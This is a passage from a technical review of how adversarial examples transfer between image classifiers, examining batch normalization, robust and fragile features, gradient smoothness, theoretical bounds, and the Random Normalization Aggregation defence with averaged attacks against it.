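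A small calculation shows how the argument would work. Let $u$ be a change to the pixels that alters a shared pattern, and let $v$ be a change at right angles to it that alters a fragile detail. Both have length 1. Near some image, suppose that the loss gradients of the surrogate and the target are

$$g_S = p_S\,u + q_S\,v, \qquad g_T = p_T\,u + q_T\,v.$$

The numbers $p$ and $q$ measure how sensitive each network is to the pattern and to the detail. The best $\ell_2$ attack of size $\varepsilon$ on the surrogate moves the image in the direction of $g_S$. The target's loss then rises by about

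$$\varepsilon\cdot\frac{p_S\,p_T + q_S\,q_T}{\sqrt{p_S^2+q_S^2}}.$$

Suppose that $p_S = p_T = 1$ and that the target does not use the detail, so $q_T = 0$. With $q_S = 1$, the attack raises the surrogate's loss by $1.41\varepsilon$ and the target's by $0.71\varepsilon$. With $q_S = 3$, these become $3.16\varepsilon$ and $0.32\varepsilon$. Making the surrogate more sensitive to a detail that the target does not use therefore makes the surrogate easier to attack directly but less useful for attacking other models. Researchers have reported both effects for BN.

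The outcome reverses if the target uses the same detail. With $q_T = 3$, the target's loss rises by $2.83\varepsilon$ when $q_S = 1$ and by $3.16\varepsilon$ when $q_S = 3$, so greater reliance on fragile details helps the attack transfer. The argument about BN therefore depends on how much networks differ in the fragile details they use.

### When networks share fragile features

Ilyas and colleagues argue that attacks transfer because networks share many non-robust features. These features are part of the data, so two networks trained on similar images are likely to learn similar ones. An attack that fools one network by altering a shared feature will then work on the other.

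They tested this with a variant of their dataset of non-robust features. They perturbed each CIFAR-10 image until a normally trained ResNet50 predicted the next class in the numbering, then gave the image that label instead of a random one. Every cat, for example, was labeled "deer". A network that learns robust features from these images, such as the visible shape of a cat, will classify ordinary cats as deer, so only a network that learns from the perturbations will classify ordinary photographs correctly.

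One network trained on these images classified 43.7% of ordinary test photographs correctly and gave the next class for 16.2%. When Ilyas and colleagues made the perturbations on an adversarially trained network instead, the figures were 5.8% and 65.5%. The perturbations from the normal network therefore contained features that help classify real images, and those from the robust network contained few.

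Ilyas and colleagues trained the five architectures described earlier on the images made with the normal ResNet50. The better an architecture learned from the perturbations, the more often the ResNet50's adversarial examples fooled an ordinary network of that architecture. This also held when they counted only targeted successes.

Five architectures are a small sample, and the experiment shows only a correlation. An architecture that is generally good at learning fine detail might score highly on both measures without sharing anything special with ResNet50. Still, the correlation is hard to explain if the perturbations are meaningless noise.

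In Galloway and colleagues' small VGG test, the attack seemed to transfer better both when the surrogate had no BN and when its normalization matched the target's. Ilyas and colleagues would predict the benefit of matching if networks with the same normalization learn similar fragile features. The general benefit of leaving BN out needs another explanation, such as the one Benz and colleagues offer.

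### Adversarial examples that do not transfer

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, replied to Ilyas and colleagues by building adversarial examples that fool one network and almost no others. An ordinary targeted attack on a network $f$ lowers its loss for the wrong label $t$. Nakkiran trained ten more networks $f_1,\dots,f_{10}$ of the same kind from different random weights and lowered

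$$L(f,x,t) + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} L(f_i,x,y),$$

where $y$ is the correct label. The second term keeps the ten other networks right while the first makes $f$ wrong. All the networks were ResNet18s trained on CIFAR-10.

Nakkiran tested the perturbed images on a newly trained ResNet18 that was not used in the attack. He also repeated the experiment with images relabelled as the next class. The table gives all results in percent. The last two columns show how a new network classified ordinary photographs after being trained on the perturbed images.

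| Attack | Fools a new ResNet18 | Correct class | Next class |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, $\ell_\infty$ | 52.1 | 23.7 | 40.4 |
| Nakkiran's, $\ell_\infty$ | 0.8 | 2.5 | 75.9 |
| PGD, $\ell_2$ | 82.5 | 33.2 | 27.3 |
| Nakkiran's, $\ell_2$ | 1.7 | 2.8 | 70.8 |

Nakkiran's attack fooled the original network at least 98.6% of the time, so weakness does not explain why it failed to transfer. A new network trained on the perturbed images learned almost nothing about real images from the perturbations. It learned from the visible content instead, and so labeled cats as deer. Nakkiran concludes that such examples exploit bugs in one network, whereas PGD mostly finds features.

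In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) accepted the result, took it as support for their view, and said that they had never meant to rule out bugs. They added Nakkiran's dataset to their plot of learning against transfer, and it fell on the trend line set by the five architectures, where examples that carry no learnable features also don't transfer.

Ilyas and colleagues find that perturbations that alter features transfer better than those that do not (bugs). Benz and colleagues argue that perturbations of robust features transfer better than those of non-robust features. Both can be right if bugs are specific to one network, non-robust features are shared by some networks, and robust features are shared by most.

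Whether extra reliance on non-robust features hurts transfer depends on what it replaces. Suppose, for illustration, that attacks transfer 90% of the time when they alter robust features, 60% of the time when they alter non-robust ones, and never when they exploit bugs. If half of a surrogate's adversarial examples alter robust features and half alter non-robust ones, 75% transfer. If the split is 20% robust and 80% non-robust, 66% transfer. But if 50% alter robust features, 20% alter non-robust ones and 30% exploit bugs, only 57% transfer, and replacing the bugs with non-robust features would raise that to 75%.

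This explanation applies to BN only if two conditions hold. First, non-robust features must replace robust ones, as the experiments with conflicting labels suggest. Second, different networks with BN must use different non-robust features, since most of the targets in Benz and colleagues' tests contain BN and should also rely on such features. If they all relied on the same ones, BN in the surrogate would make the attacks transfer better.

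The features a surrogate relies on limit which changes can fool it, but the algorithm determines which of those changes the attack finds. In Nakkiran's experiment, adversarial examples generated on the same ResNet18 transferred 52.1% of the time with one attack and 0.8% with another.

### Stopping the surrogate's training early

BN is only one way to change which features a surrogate uses. If the explanation is right, other changes that favor robust features should also improve transfer. Benz and colleagues had found that networks learn mainly robust features at first and non-robust ones later, so they tested surrogates from different points in training.

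They trained a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 and attacked five targets with adversarial examples generated from it at successive epochs. Transfer rose sharply in the early epochs, then fell gradually for the rest of training. Benz and colleagues saw the same pattern with a ResNet18 trained on ImageNet. Adversarial examples from a fully trained surrogate, which attackers normally use, therefore transferred less well than those from an earlier epoch.

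The early rise is easy to explain, because a network that has learned almost nothing cannot guide an attack. The feature argument predicts the later fall, but other things also change during training. The direction of the loss gradient becomes less stable from one point to the next, as Benz and colleagues' LIGS measurements showed, and the network may begin to memorize its training images.

Nakkiran gives an example in which memorization makes a network vulnerable to attack even though the data contain no non-robust features. He built a dataset of images that are entirely black or entirely white, apart from a little pixel noise, and gave a tenth of them the wrong label. A linear classifier can separate the two kinds perfectly, even if an attacker shifts every pixel by 0.9 on a scale where black is −1 and white is +1. He trained a ResNet18 on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of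 the labels. An attacker could then change its answer on almost every test image with a shift of 0.01. When training stopped after one epoch, the network was robust.

Nakkiran attributes this to the network having to bend its decision boundary sharply to fit the wrong labels. He did not test transfer on this dataset, and CIFAR-10 has far fewer wrong labels. But the example shows that a network can become more fragile late in training without moving from robust to non-robust features. The fall in Benz and colleagues' curves could have a similar cause.

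### Adversarially trained surrogates

Adversarial training discourages a network from using non-robust features, so it should produce good surrogates. Benz and colleagues tried two adversarially trained ResNet50s with BN on ImageNet, one trained with an $\ell_2$ limit of 3 and the other with an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 4 (presumably in brightness steps).

With I-FGSM, the reported average success rates for ResNet50 are 74.2% with BN, 90.3% without it, and 97.5% for the $\ell_2$-trained network with BN. These averages again cover the five targets other than ResNet50.

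| Attack | Ordinary, with BN | Ordinary, without BN | Adversarial, $\ell_2$ | Adversarial, $\ell_\infty$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 69.1 | 88.7 | 97.2 | 94.8 |
| MI-FGSM | 79.4 | 90.9 | 95.8 | 92.5 |
| TI-FGSM | 72.8 | 90.1 | 97.4 | 95.1 |
| DI-FGSM | 89.4 | 96.4 | 95.4 | 90.7 |

Under the first three attacks, the adversarially trained networks are the best surrogates and the ordinary network without BN comes next, as the feature argument predicts. BN does not prevent good transfer if the network has learned the right features. Engstrom and colleagues make a similar point about direct attacks. Networks with BN become fairly robust when they train on a robust dataset, so BN cannot be the whole cause of vulnerability.

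DI-FGSM is an exception to this pattern, because the unnormalized surrogate does slightly better than both adversarially trained ones. The results for individual targets are more informative here than the averages. The ordinary surrogate with BN beat the $\ell_\infty$-trained one on four of the five targets, including VGG19, where the success rates were 96.9% and 85.8%. Its average was lower only because of Inception-v3, where the rates were 59.8% and 88.6%.

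Most rates are above 90%, so small differences are weak evidence of which surrogate is better in general. But against VGG19, using a more robust surrogate lowered the rate by 11 points, perhaps because the adversarially trained network doesn't use some features that VGG19 relies on. An attack through that network would then leave those features intact, whereas DI-FGSM on an ordinary surrogate may alter them.

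### Surrogates with only a little robustness

If robust surrogates can miss features that their targets use, the best surrogate may be only slightly robust. *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* (Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon, 2021) tested this using targeted attacks and a series of ResNet50s that others had trained on ImageNet to resist $\ell_2$ attacks of different sizes.

For each of 1,000 images, they ran 300 steps of an attack that combines momentum, input diversity and translation invariance, with perturbations limited to 16/255. The attack raised the network's raw score for the chosen class, which they call the logit loss, instead of using the usual cross-entropy loss. The table gives success rates in percent for three perturbation sizes in adversarial training, where 0 means ordinary training.

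| Target | 0 | 0.1 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 40.0 | 78.8 | 62.4 |
| Inception-v3 | 43.6 | 73.1 | 55.0 |
| MobileNetV2 | 22.9 | 52.5 | 47.2 |
| DenseNet121 | 77.9 | 84.0 | 67.0 |
| ViT | 3.9 | 33.4 | 36.0 |
| CLIP | 0.4 | 11.2 | 26.7 |

Attacks on every convolutional target succeeded most often at a training size of about 0.1 and less often at larger sizes. The two vision transformers in the table, ViT and CLIP (which was trained to match images with captions), were more vulnerable to attacks from the surrogate trained at size 1. A slightly robust surrogate also improved untargeted attacks on convolutional networks.

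A training size of 0.1 is tiny. Spread evenly over a 224 by 224 colour image, it shifts each value by about a fifteenth of a brightness step. The attack could shift every value by 16 steps, an $\ell_2$ length of about 24, which is about 240 times as large.

That difference explains how an attack can succeed by changing robust features, even though, by definition, an allowed perturbation cannot make them useless or misleading. A feature that withstands a change of length 0.1 may not withstand one of length 24. Robust surrogates are useful because the attack is much larger than the changes they were trained to resist. When Ilyas and colleagues attacked a robust network with a perturbation no larger than those it had trained on, the attack mostly failed to change the network's answer.

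Springer and colleagues suggest that transfer falls after the peak because a very robust network ignores many of the non-robust features that ordinary networks rely on, so an attack on it leaves those features unchanged. When the targets were themselves adversarially trained, with a size of 3, attacks from an ordinary surrogate failed, and success increased with the surrogate's robustness, with no such fall. This fits the view that transfer depends on how much the features of the surrogate and target overlap, and that no kind of feature is best for every target.

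They also tested overlap more directly. They changed an image to match chosen activations in the surrogate's last hidden layer, rather than to reach a class. They then checked whether the target's activations changed in a corresponding way. There was little correspondence between ordinary networks, but images made with slightly robust surrogates changed the features of every ordinary network tested.

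This is the best support for the step that Benz and colleagues left as an assumption. Ordinary networks appear to differ considerably in the features they use, and a slightly robust network uses features that all of them respond to. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* proposes that non-robust features respond to small parts of robust ones, which would explain this. An attack that changes a robust feature also changes its parts, so it can affect many targets even though each may depend on a different part.

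However, the peak at 0.1 depends on the attack's loss function. With cross-entropy loss, the surrogate trained at size 1 did better than the one trained at 0.1 on six of the eight convolutional targets. Success on VGG16 rose from 59.4% to 69.3%, whereas it fell from 78.8% to 62.4% with the logit loss. The networks and their features were the same in both cases, so missing features alone cannot explain the fall, and how well the attack exploits the surrogate must matter too.

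These experiments also don't show where an unnormalized surrogate would fall on the scale. Springer and colleagues used only ResNet50, which normally contains BN. Benz and colleagues compared an unnormalized network with adversarially trained ones, but only at high levels of robustness and in untargeted attacks. Their $\ell_2$-trained network was trained on perturbations of size 3, well above the best value for targeted attacks on convolutional networks.

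### Smoothness and alignment without features

Another account of transfer needs only the shape of the two networks' losses. For a small $\ell_2$ attack on the surrogate, the rise in the target's loss is approximately

$$\varepsilon\cdot\|g_T\|\cdot\cos\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two networks' gradients. The attack transfers well if the target's gradient is large and points in nearly the same direction as the surrogate's. Ambra Demontis and colleagues proposed both quantities in 2019 as predictors of transfer, together with a third, which is how much the loss at a given point varies between surrogates trained on different sets of data. If it varies widely, an attack may exploit a peculiarity of one surrogate that other networks do not share.

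The smoothness of the surrogate's loss around the image also matters, because strong attacks take many steps. If the surrogate's gradient changes direction sharply as the image changes, the attack follows irregularities in the loss that are specific to that network. It may end at an image that the surrogate misclassifies but a slightly different network would classify correctly. On a smooth loss, the steps keep roughly the same direction, so the result depends less on the details of one network.

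According to Benz and colleagues' LIGS measurements, BN makes the gradient's direction change more quickly as the image changes. LIGS measures smoothness by comparing one network's gradients at two nearby images, while $\cos\theta$ compares two networks' gradients at the same image. A surrogate could score well on one measure and badly on the other.

Smoothness can also explain all of Benz and colleagues' transfer results. LIGS is higher without BN, higher early in training, and close to 1 after adversarial training, so all three changes that improved transfer also made the gradient steadier. The experiments therefore cannot show whether the features or the smoothness improved transfer.

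Gradient alignment is less of a rival to the shared-features explanation than smoothness is. In the calculation with a pattern and a detail, the gradients align exactly to the extent that the two networks are sensitive to the same things. If two networks share features, their gradients should align, so measuring the angle between the gradients is one way to detect shared features. Smoothness is the real alternative because a network can have a perfectly steady gradient whatever features it uses.

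*Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2023) attributes the success of slightly robust surrogates to a trade-off. More adversarial training makes the surrogate smoother but its gradients less similar to those of ordinary targets, so transfer is best at an intermediate level of robustness. This explains the peak that Springer and colleagues found, and the explanation doesn't mention features. However, the gradients could well become less similar because the surrogate doesn't use features that the targets use.

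The same work shows how much other changes in training can affect transfer. Mixup trains a network on blends of two images, and CutMix pastes part of one image into another. With perturbations limited to 8/255, adversarial examples from a normally trained surrogate fooled VGG16 71.4% of the time. Training the surrogate with mixup reduced this to 49.1% at a mild setting and 27.6% at a strong one, and CutMix reduced it to 37.6% and 15.7%.

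The reported spread was at most 3.5 points for any of these figures, so chance does not explain the differences, which are as large as any that researchers have found for BN. Either account could explain them, because success rates alone do not show whether mixup changed the surrogate's features, its smoothness, or both. Still, differences this large mean that researchers should compare surrogates trained with the same data augmentation before attributing a gap in transfer to BN.

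### Flat regions and a bound on transfer

Attacks that search for smooth parts of the loss on a fixed surrogate give better evidence for smoothness. Before each step, one such attack, reverse adversarial perturbation (RAP), searches for the small change that would most undo the attack so far, adds it to the image, and computes the gradient there. The attack ends in a flat region of high loss, where no such change would easily undo it.

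Wang and colleagues ran RAP on the same ResNet50 as the other attacks in their benchmark. I-FGSM fooled VGG16 36.5% of the time, and RAP fooled it 87.8% of the time. The rates were 17.7% and 63.0% for Inception-v3, and 7.5% and 23.8% for ViT. Momentum alone raised the VGG16 rate to 57.9%, so steadier steps account for part of the gain, but RAP added another 30 points.

These gains came without changing what the surrogate had learned, so to that extent they count against explaining transfer by features alone. But Nakkiran's examples had already shown that different attacks on the same network can alter different things. A bug, meaning a flaw peculiar to one network, may occupy only a narrow region of image space, while changing a widely shared feature raises the loss over a broad region. If so, RAP would improve transfer by steering the attack away from bugs. Nobody has trained new networks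 on RAP's perturbations to test whether they contain more learnable features than I-FGSM's.

*Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* gives flatness a theoretical basis. It treats the surrogates as samples from one distribution of networks and the targets as samples from another. The expected failure of an adversarial example on the targets then has an upper limit of the form

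$$\text{loss on surrogates} + \text{sharpness} + \text{discrepancy},$$

plus terms that depend on the number of surrogates. Here a low loss means that the attack is working. Sharpness measures how quickly the attack stops working near the adversarial example, and discrepancy measures how differently surrogates and targets respond to attacks.

An adversarial example that fools the surrogates may fail on new networks, just as a network that fits its training images may fail on new images. Standard learning theory bounds the error on new images if they come from the same distribution as the training images. A ResNet50 surrogate and a ViT target don't come from the same distribution of networks, so the extra discrepancy term is needed.

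The theory doesn't include features, but it doesn't rule them out. Two networks that rely on different features would probably have a large discrepancy, and the bound does not identify the source of a discrepancy. The bound is also only an upper limit on failure. Reducing sharpness lowers this limit, but the attack could already have been failing much less than the limit allowed, so the bound doesn't show how much of BN's effect is due to smoothness.

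The smoothness account predicts that DI-FGSM should help most on a surrogate with an erratic gradient, because its random resizing averages out some of the variation in the gradient. The existing data fit this prediction poorly. On ImageNet, DI-FGSM removed about two thirds of the failures for both ResNet50 with BN and the unnormalized version. It raised the average success rate by 20 points with BN and by 8 without, but the unnormalized network had less room to improve. The comparison is indirect, since the random changes may do more than smooth the gradient.

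### Separating the two accounts

To separate the effect of features from that of smoothness, researchers would have to change one and hold the other fixed. Benz and colleagues smoothed a BN network by adding LIGS to the training objective, but this also made the network much more robust and may have changed its features.

Sharpness-aware minimization looks more suitable. Crawford and colleagues found that it made a ResNet50 smoother without changing how fragile its features were. An experimenter could use it to train a surrogate with BN, adjusting the strength of the method until the surrogate's LIGS matched that of an ordinary unnormalized network. The two surrogates should also have the same accuracy on ordinary images and be trained with the same data augmentation.

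If smoothness explains the effect of BN, attacks from the smoothed surrogate should transfer about as well as attacks from the unnormalized one. In Benz and colleagues' ImageNet test with I-FGSM, transfer would rise from 69% to nearly 89%. If reliance on fragile features explains the effect, transfer should stay close to 69%, because the smoothed surrogate still relies on them. A result in between would measure how much each contributes. The targets should include networks with and without BN, since a surrogate that shares fragile features with its targets could otherwise appear better than it is.

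## What happens when batch normalization is replaced by something else?

Replacing BN with instance, layer or group normalization leaves a network about as easy to attack as before, and sometimes easier. Removing normalization makes the network more robust but lowers accuracy unless something else stabilizes training.

### Instance, layer and group normalization

Benz and colleagues trained seven networks in five versions each, one without normalization and one for each of the four kinds of normalization layer. They attacked all of them using PGD with an $\ell_2$ limit of 0.25. The table gives percent accuracy for five of the seven networks, first on ordinary images and then under attack.

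| Normalization | SVHN, VGG16 | CIFAR-10, VGG16 | CIFAR-10, ResNet50 | ImageNet, ResNet18 | ImageNet, ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.76 / 62.24 | 91.89 / 34.02 | 92.15 / 29.24 | 66.51 / 30.44 | 71.60 / 28.00 |
| Batch | 96.43 / 52.90 | 93.70 / 28.61 | 95.60 / 9.15 | 70.50 / 16.79 | 76.54 / 19.50 |
| Instance | 96.64 / 47.43 | 90.73 / 13.44 | 93.40 / 10.80 | 63.14 / 14.29 | 67.97 / 13.65 |
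| Layer | 96.18 / 59.55 | 92.51 / 28.92 | 90.37 / 7.24 | 68.36 / 19.72 | 71.08 / 17.38 |
| Group | 96.21 / 59.50 | 92.83 / 26.73 | 92.61 / 6.43 | 69.02 / 19.76 | 74.69 / 20.34 |

The unnormalized version was the most robust in all seven cases. Instance normalization gave the lowest accuracy under attack in every case except ResNet50 on CIFAR-10. Layer and group normalization each did better than BN in five cases, but always by less than seven points.

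These results narrow down why BN makes networks vulnerable. Instance, layer and group normalization also reduce robustness, even though they don't mix information between images or store running statistics. An explanation that depends on either of those features, such as the mismatch between attacked images and running statistics that Awais and colleagues blame, can't account for these losses, though it could still explain some additional harm from BN.

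The results also help answer the objection that normalized networks are less robust only because they are more accurate. On ImageNet, the ResNet50 with layer normalization was slightly less accurate than the unnormalized one on ordinary images, but its accuracy under attack was 10.6 points lower. The version with instance normalization did worse on both measures. Of the images that each ResNet50 classified correctly before the attack, the unnormalized network still classified about 39% correctly under attack, while the normalized ones classified between 20% and 27% correctly.

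### Does instance normalization discard robust features?

Instance normalization takes each channel of each image separately, subtracts its mean and divides by its standard deviation. Halving the contrast of a photograph makes the first filter's responses vary half as much, but the standard deviation that divides them is also half as large, so the output hardly changes. A colour tint adds roughly the same amount to every response in a channel, and subtracting the mean removes it. The network therefore loses most information about contrast and colour cast, which researchers call style.

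Benz and colleagues suggest that style is a robust feature, because changing it usually takes large changes to the pixels. A network that discards style would have fewer robust features and would have to rely more on fragile ones. They support this by noting that VGG16 with instance normalization was unusually accurate on low-contrast images. But that accuracy follows from the layer's arithmetic and doesn't show which features the network used instead of style.

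The SVHN results fit the suggestion poorly. The colour and contrast of a house number give little information about which digit it shows, so the network should lose few useful features by discarding them. Ordinary accuracy did rise slightly with instance normalization, but accuracy under attack fell by about 15 points for VGG16 and 18 for VGG11.

Another possible cause is that instance normalization magnifies the attacker's changes. It divides each channel by that channel's standard deviation within the image. If the channel barely responds to the image, this value is tiny, and dividing by it enlarges whatever the attacker has added. BN instead divides by a stored value that is the same for every image. This explanation is a conjecture, because Benz and colleagues did not measure how much either layer magnifies small changes.

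### Attacks between networks with different normalization

The results above come from attacking each network directly. Dong, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Random Normalization Aggregation for Adversarial Defense*, also tested how well attacks transfer between networks with different normalization layers. They trained CIFAR-10 networks with each of the four standard kinds and with batch group normalization, which shares one mean and one variance among a group of channels but, like BN, uses running statistics at inference.

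Against seven-step PGD, adversarially trained networks kept around 50% accuracy when the attack was white-box and, in most cases, around 70% when the adversarial examples came from a network with another kind of normalization. For example, the network with layer normalization kept 71.29% accuracy on examples from the network with batch normalization and 74.34% on examples from the one with instance normalization.

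Dong and colleagues attribute the 20-point gap mainly to the difference in normalization. But attacks usually work best on the network that produced them, whatever layers it has. The experiment needed a control pair of networks with the same normalization but different random starting weights. Without one, it cannot show how much of the gap would remain if the normalization matched.

Dong and colleagues then compared the networks' gradients by computing the cosine of the angle between the two loss gradients for each pair and plotting a histogram. Gradients were much more similar between BN and batch group normalization, which both use running statistics, than between BN and instance normalization. In general, gradients were more similar when both layers used running statistics or when both computed their statistics from the image itself. This fits Galloway and colleagues' small VGG test,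 in which attacks seemed to transfer better between networks with matching normalization.

### A theoretical limit on transfer

Dong and colleagues explain their results with a theorem that adapts earlier work by Zhuolin Yang and others. For two networks $a$ and $b$ and an attack of $\ell_2$ size at most $\varepsilon$, it limits the transfer success rate $T$:

$$T \le \frac{R_a+R_b}{L_{\min}-\varepsilon\,M\left(\sqrt{\frac{1+S}{2}}+1\right)-\varepsilon^2\max(\beta_a,\beta_b)}.$$

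The terms have the following meanings:

- $R_a$ and $R_b$ are the two networks' average losses on ordinary data.
- $L_{\min}$ is the smallest loss that either network gives for the attacker's chosen wrong label.
- $M$ is the length of the largest loss gradient in either network.
- $S$ is an upper limit on the cosine similarity of their gradients.
- $\beta_a$ and $\beta_b$ measure how quickly each gradient can change, so a smooth network has a small $\beta$.

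As an invented example, let $R_a = R_b = 0.1$, $L_{\min} = 2$, $\varepsilon M = 0.5$, $S = 0$ and $\varepsilon^2\max(\beta_a,\beta_b) = 0.25$. At most 22% of attacks can then transfer. If the gradients are perfectly aligned, so that $S = 1$, the limit rises to 27%. If instead $S = 0$ but both networks are smoother, so that the last term falls to 0.05, the limit drops to 18%. If the gradients are twice as long as in the original example, the limit exceeds 400%, so it doesn't restrict transfer.

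Smoothness lowers the limit because a small attack can't reduce the loss for the wrong label much when the loss is nearly flat. The theorem is therefore partly about how hard the networks are to attack in the first place. It is also symmetric in the two networks, so it can't be used to tell which would make the better surrogate.

Normalization enters through the gradient. Take a group of $G$ activations that share a mean and a standard deviation $\sigma$. Let $g$ be the loss gradient at the layer's output and $\hat{x}$ the normalized activations. With stored statistics, the squared length of the gradient at the layer's input is

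$$\frac{\gamma^2}{\sigma^2}\,\|g\|^2.$$

If the layer computes its statistics from the group itself, as instance, layer and group normalization do, the squared length becomes

$$\frac{\gamma^2}{\sigma^2}\left(\|g\|^2-\frac{1}{G}\Big(\sum_i g_i\Big)^2-\frac{1}{G}\Big(\sum_i g_i\hat{x}_i\Big)^2\right).$$

The two subtracted terms appear because shifting or rescaling the whole group no longer affects the output. For the values 2, 4, 6 and 8, the normalized activations are about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. If $g$ is (0, 0, 0, 1), the subtracted terms for the last entry are 0.25 and about 0.45, which reduces that entry from 1 to about 0.30. The length of the whole gradient falls from 1 to about 0.55, before multiplication by $\gamma/\sigma$.

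Dong and colleagues conclude that layers like these make networks smoother and lower the limit on transfer, especially when the groups are small. Instance normalization, which has the smallest groups, gave the smoothest surface in their plots of the loss around an image.

That conclusion requires $\gamma$ and $\sigma$ to be the same in both kinds of network. If the standard deviation within one image is half the stored value, the gradient's length in the example doubles to about 1.10, which is longer than with stored statistics. The subtracted terms can also be very small, so differences in $\sigma$ could easily outweigh them. A gradient in a random direction loses on average $2/G$ of its squared length. With instance normalization, that is about 0.2% in a 32 by 32 grid and 12.5% in a 4 by 4 grid.

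The argument also assumes that the two networks have the same weights, so that $g$ is the same for both. But networks trained separately with different normalization layers learn different weights. The theorem gives only an upper limit, so a smaller limit for one pair of networks doesn't mean that attacks transfer less between them. Dong and colleagues don't report the limit's value for any pair, so there is no way to tell how close it comes to the measured rates.

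### Two measures of smoothness

According to the theorem, smoother networks should allow less transfer. Benz and colleagues found the opposite when they compared surrogates with and without BN. Attacks transferred better from the surrogates with steadier gradients. However, instance normalization does badly in both studies.

The two groups measured different things. LIGS, which Benz and colleagues use, depends only on the direction of the gradient, whereas $\beta$ depends on the size of the change in the gradient. If the gradient turns from (0.03, 0.04) to (0.04, −0.03), the two vectors are perpendicular, so LIGS is 0, but the change has a length of only about 0.07. If both vectors were 100 times as long, LIGS would still be 0, but the change would have a length of about 7. A network with small but erratic gradients can therefore be smooth by $\beta$ and rough by LIGS.

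Benz and colleagues found that all four normalization layers lowered LIGS relative to an unnormalized network. Dong and colleagues didn't test an unnormalized network, so their ranking doesn't show whether instance normalization makes a network smoother than one without normalization.

Dong and colleagues measured the success of transferred PGD attacks and found it relatively low for surrogates with instance normalization, after both normal and adversarial training. Benz and colleagues do not report success rates for surrogates with instance, layer or group normalization, and their closest evidence is the test with images extracted from VGG16 networks. After normal training, the other networks recognized only 30% to 43% of the images from the network with instance normalization, fewer than from any other version.

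That low success may be due to the surrogate's low robustness rather than to smoothness. Springer and colleagues found that attacks on adversarially trained targets worked better when the surrogate was itself more robust. Among Dong and colleagues' adversarially trained ResNet18s, the one with instance normalization was the least robust, with 42.76% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD, compared with 52.16% for the one with BN.

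### A defence that picks its normalization at random

Dong and colleagues use the weak transfer between normalization layers as a defence, which they call Random Normalization Aggregation (RNA). In their CIFAR-10 ResNet18, each of the 20 normalization layers contains both BN and instance normalization. For each image it classifies, the network uses one of the two, chosen at random, in each layer, which gives $2^{20}$, or about a million, possible paths through the network.

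An attacker who knows all the weights still doesn't know which path the network will use. The attacker computes gradients on one path, but the network will almost certainly classify the image on another, so a white-box attack becomes a kind of transfer attack. During training, the algorithm likewise picks a path, crafts adversarial examples on it, then picks another path and updates the weights so that the network classifies those examples correctly there.

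The table compares the CIFAR-10 accuracy, in percent, of an adversarially trained ResNet18 with BN and the same network with RNA. The perturbation limit is 8/255 for FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack. DeepFool has no fixed limit and searches for the smallest change that alters the network's prediction.

| Attack | BN | RNA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.84 | 84.29 |
| FGSM | 56.70 | 63.10 |
| PGD, 20 steps | 52.16 | 60.69 |
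| Carlini-Wagner | 78.46 | 84.45 |
| DeepFool | 0.35 | 76.73 |
| AutoAttack | 47.69 | 65.61 |

RNA raised accuracy under PGD by 8.53 points and improved accuracy on ordinary images. For a WideResNet, accuracy under PGD rose from 55.06% to 63.34%. On ImageNet, a ResNet50 with RNA had 54.61% accuracy under 50 steps of PGD with a limit of 4/255, compared with 42.72% for the best other defence that Dong and colleagues list.

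The choice of normalization layers matters more than the number of paths. Random choice between group and layer normalization gave 46.67% accuracy under PGD, only about a point more than either layer on its own. BN combined with layer normalization gave 55.67%. Selecting each layer's group size freely from many options between 1 and 64 channels greatly increased the number of paths, but accuracy fell to 46.42%.

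In the best combination, an attack crafted on one path left an average of 61.09% accuracy on another path that differed in 10 of the 20 layers. That is lower than the roughly 70% that Dong and colleagues found between separately trained networks. Attacks probably transfer better between paths because the paths share convolutional filters.

### Attacks that average over the randomness

An attacker doesn't have to guess the path. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) describes a standard way to attack random defences, called expectation over transformation (EOT). At each step, the attacker samples several random versions of the defence and averages their gradients. Against RNA, with $K$ sampled paths $p_1,\dots,p_K$, the attacker would use

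$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\nabla_x L\big(f_{p_k}(x),\,y\big).$$

The resulting change to the image should work on many paths instead of exploiting the quirks of one. EOT reduced the accuracy of a defence that randomly transforms images from 32.8% to 0.0%.

Dong and colleagues mention EOT among related work but do not report results for it, and apparently no one has since published a test of RNA against an averaged attack. Their results suggest that one is needed. In their tests on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, AutoAttack lowered the accuracy of every network with fixed normalization more than 20-step PGD did. RNA, however, kept 65.61% accuracy under AutoAttack and 60.69% under PGD. AutoAttack is normally the stronger test, so the randomness is probably interfering with it.

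The Carlini-Wagner result supports the same conclusion. RNA's accuracy was slightly higher under the attack than on ordinary images, so the attack had essentially no effect. This attack and DeepFool both tend to produce changes just large enough to fool the network. A change that barely succeeds on one path can easily fail on the next, even if a slightly larger change would have worked on both.

Averaging does not always help the attacker. In *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* (2023), EOT was no stronger than ordinary PGD against another random defence. Some protection may survive because, as *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) explains, the attacker optimizes against an average of many versions, but the defence classifies the image with a single random version. Even an averaged attack is therefore a transfer attack, so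 RNA could keep part of its advantage.

If the system lets the attacker submit the same image repeatedly, though, the random choice of path becomes a weakness. An image that fools only 20% of the paths has about an 89% chance of fooling the network at least once in ten independent tries.

### Randomly masking a surrogate's batch normalization parameters

An attacker can also add randomness to the surrogate. Su, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RaPA*, found that adversarial examples depend heavily on a small part of the network that produced them. They crafted targeted adversarial examples on a ResNet50, then removed the 0.5% of its parameters that mattered most for each example. The input-diversity attack's success rate on the ResNet50 fell from 98.2% to 16.0%. Removing the least important 0.5% made no difference.

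At each step, their attack masks a random selection of parameters by setting them to zero. It averages the gradients over several such selections so that the adversarial example can't depend too much on any one parameter. For ResNet50, each parameter eligible for masking has a 5% chance of being set to zero. The table gives average targeted success rates in percent on 16 target networks for different choices of masked ResNet50 layers, with a perturbation limit of 16/255.

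| Layers masked | Success rate |
|---|---|
| BN scale and shift only | 72.1 |
| Convolutional layers only | 65.1 |
| Fully connected layer only | 41.1 |
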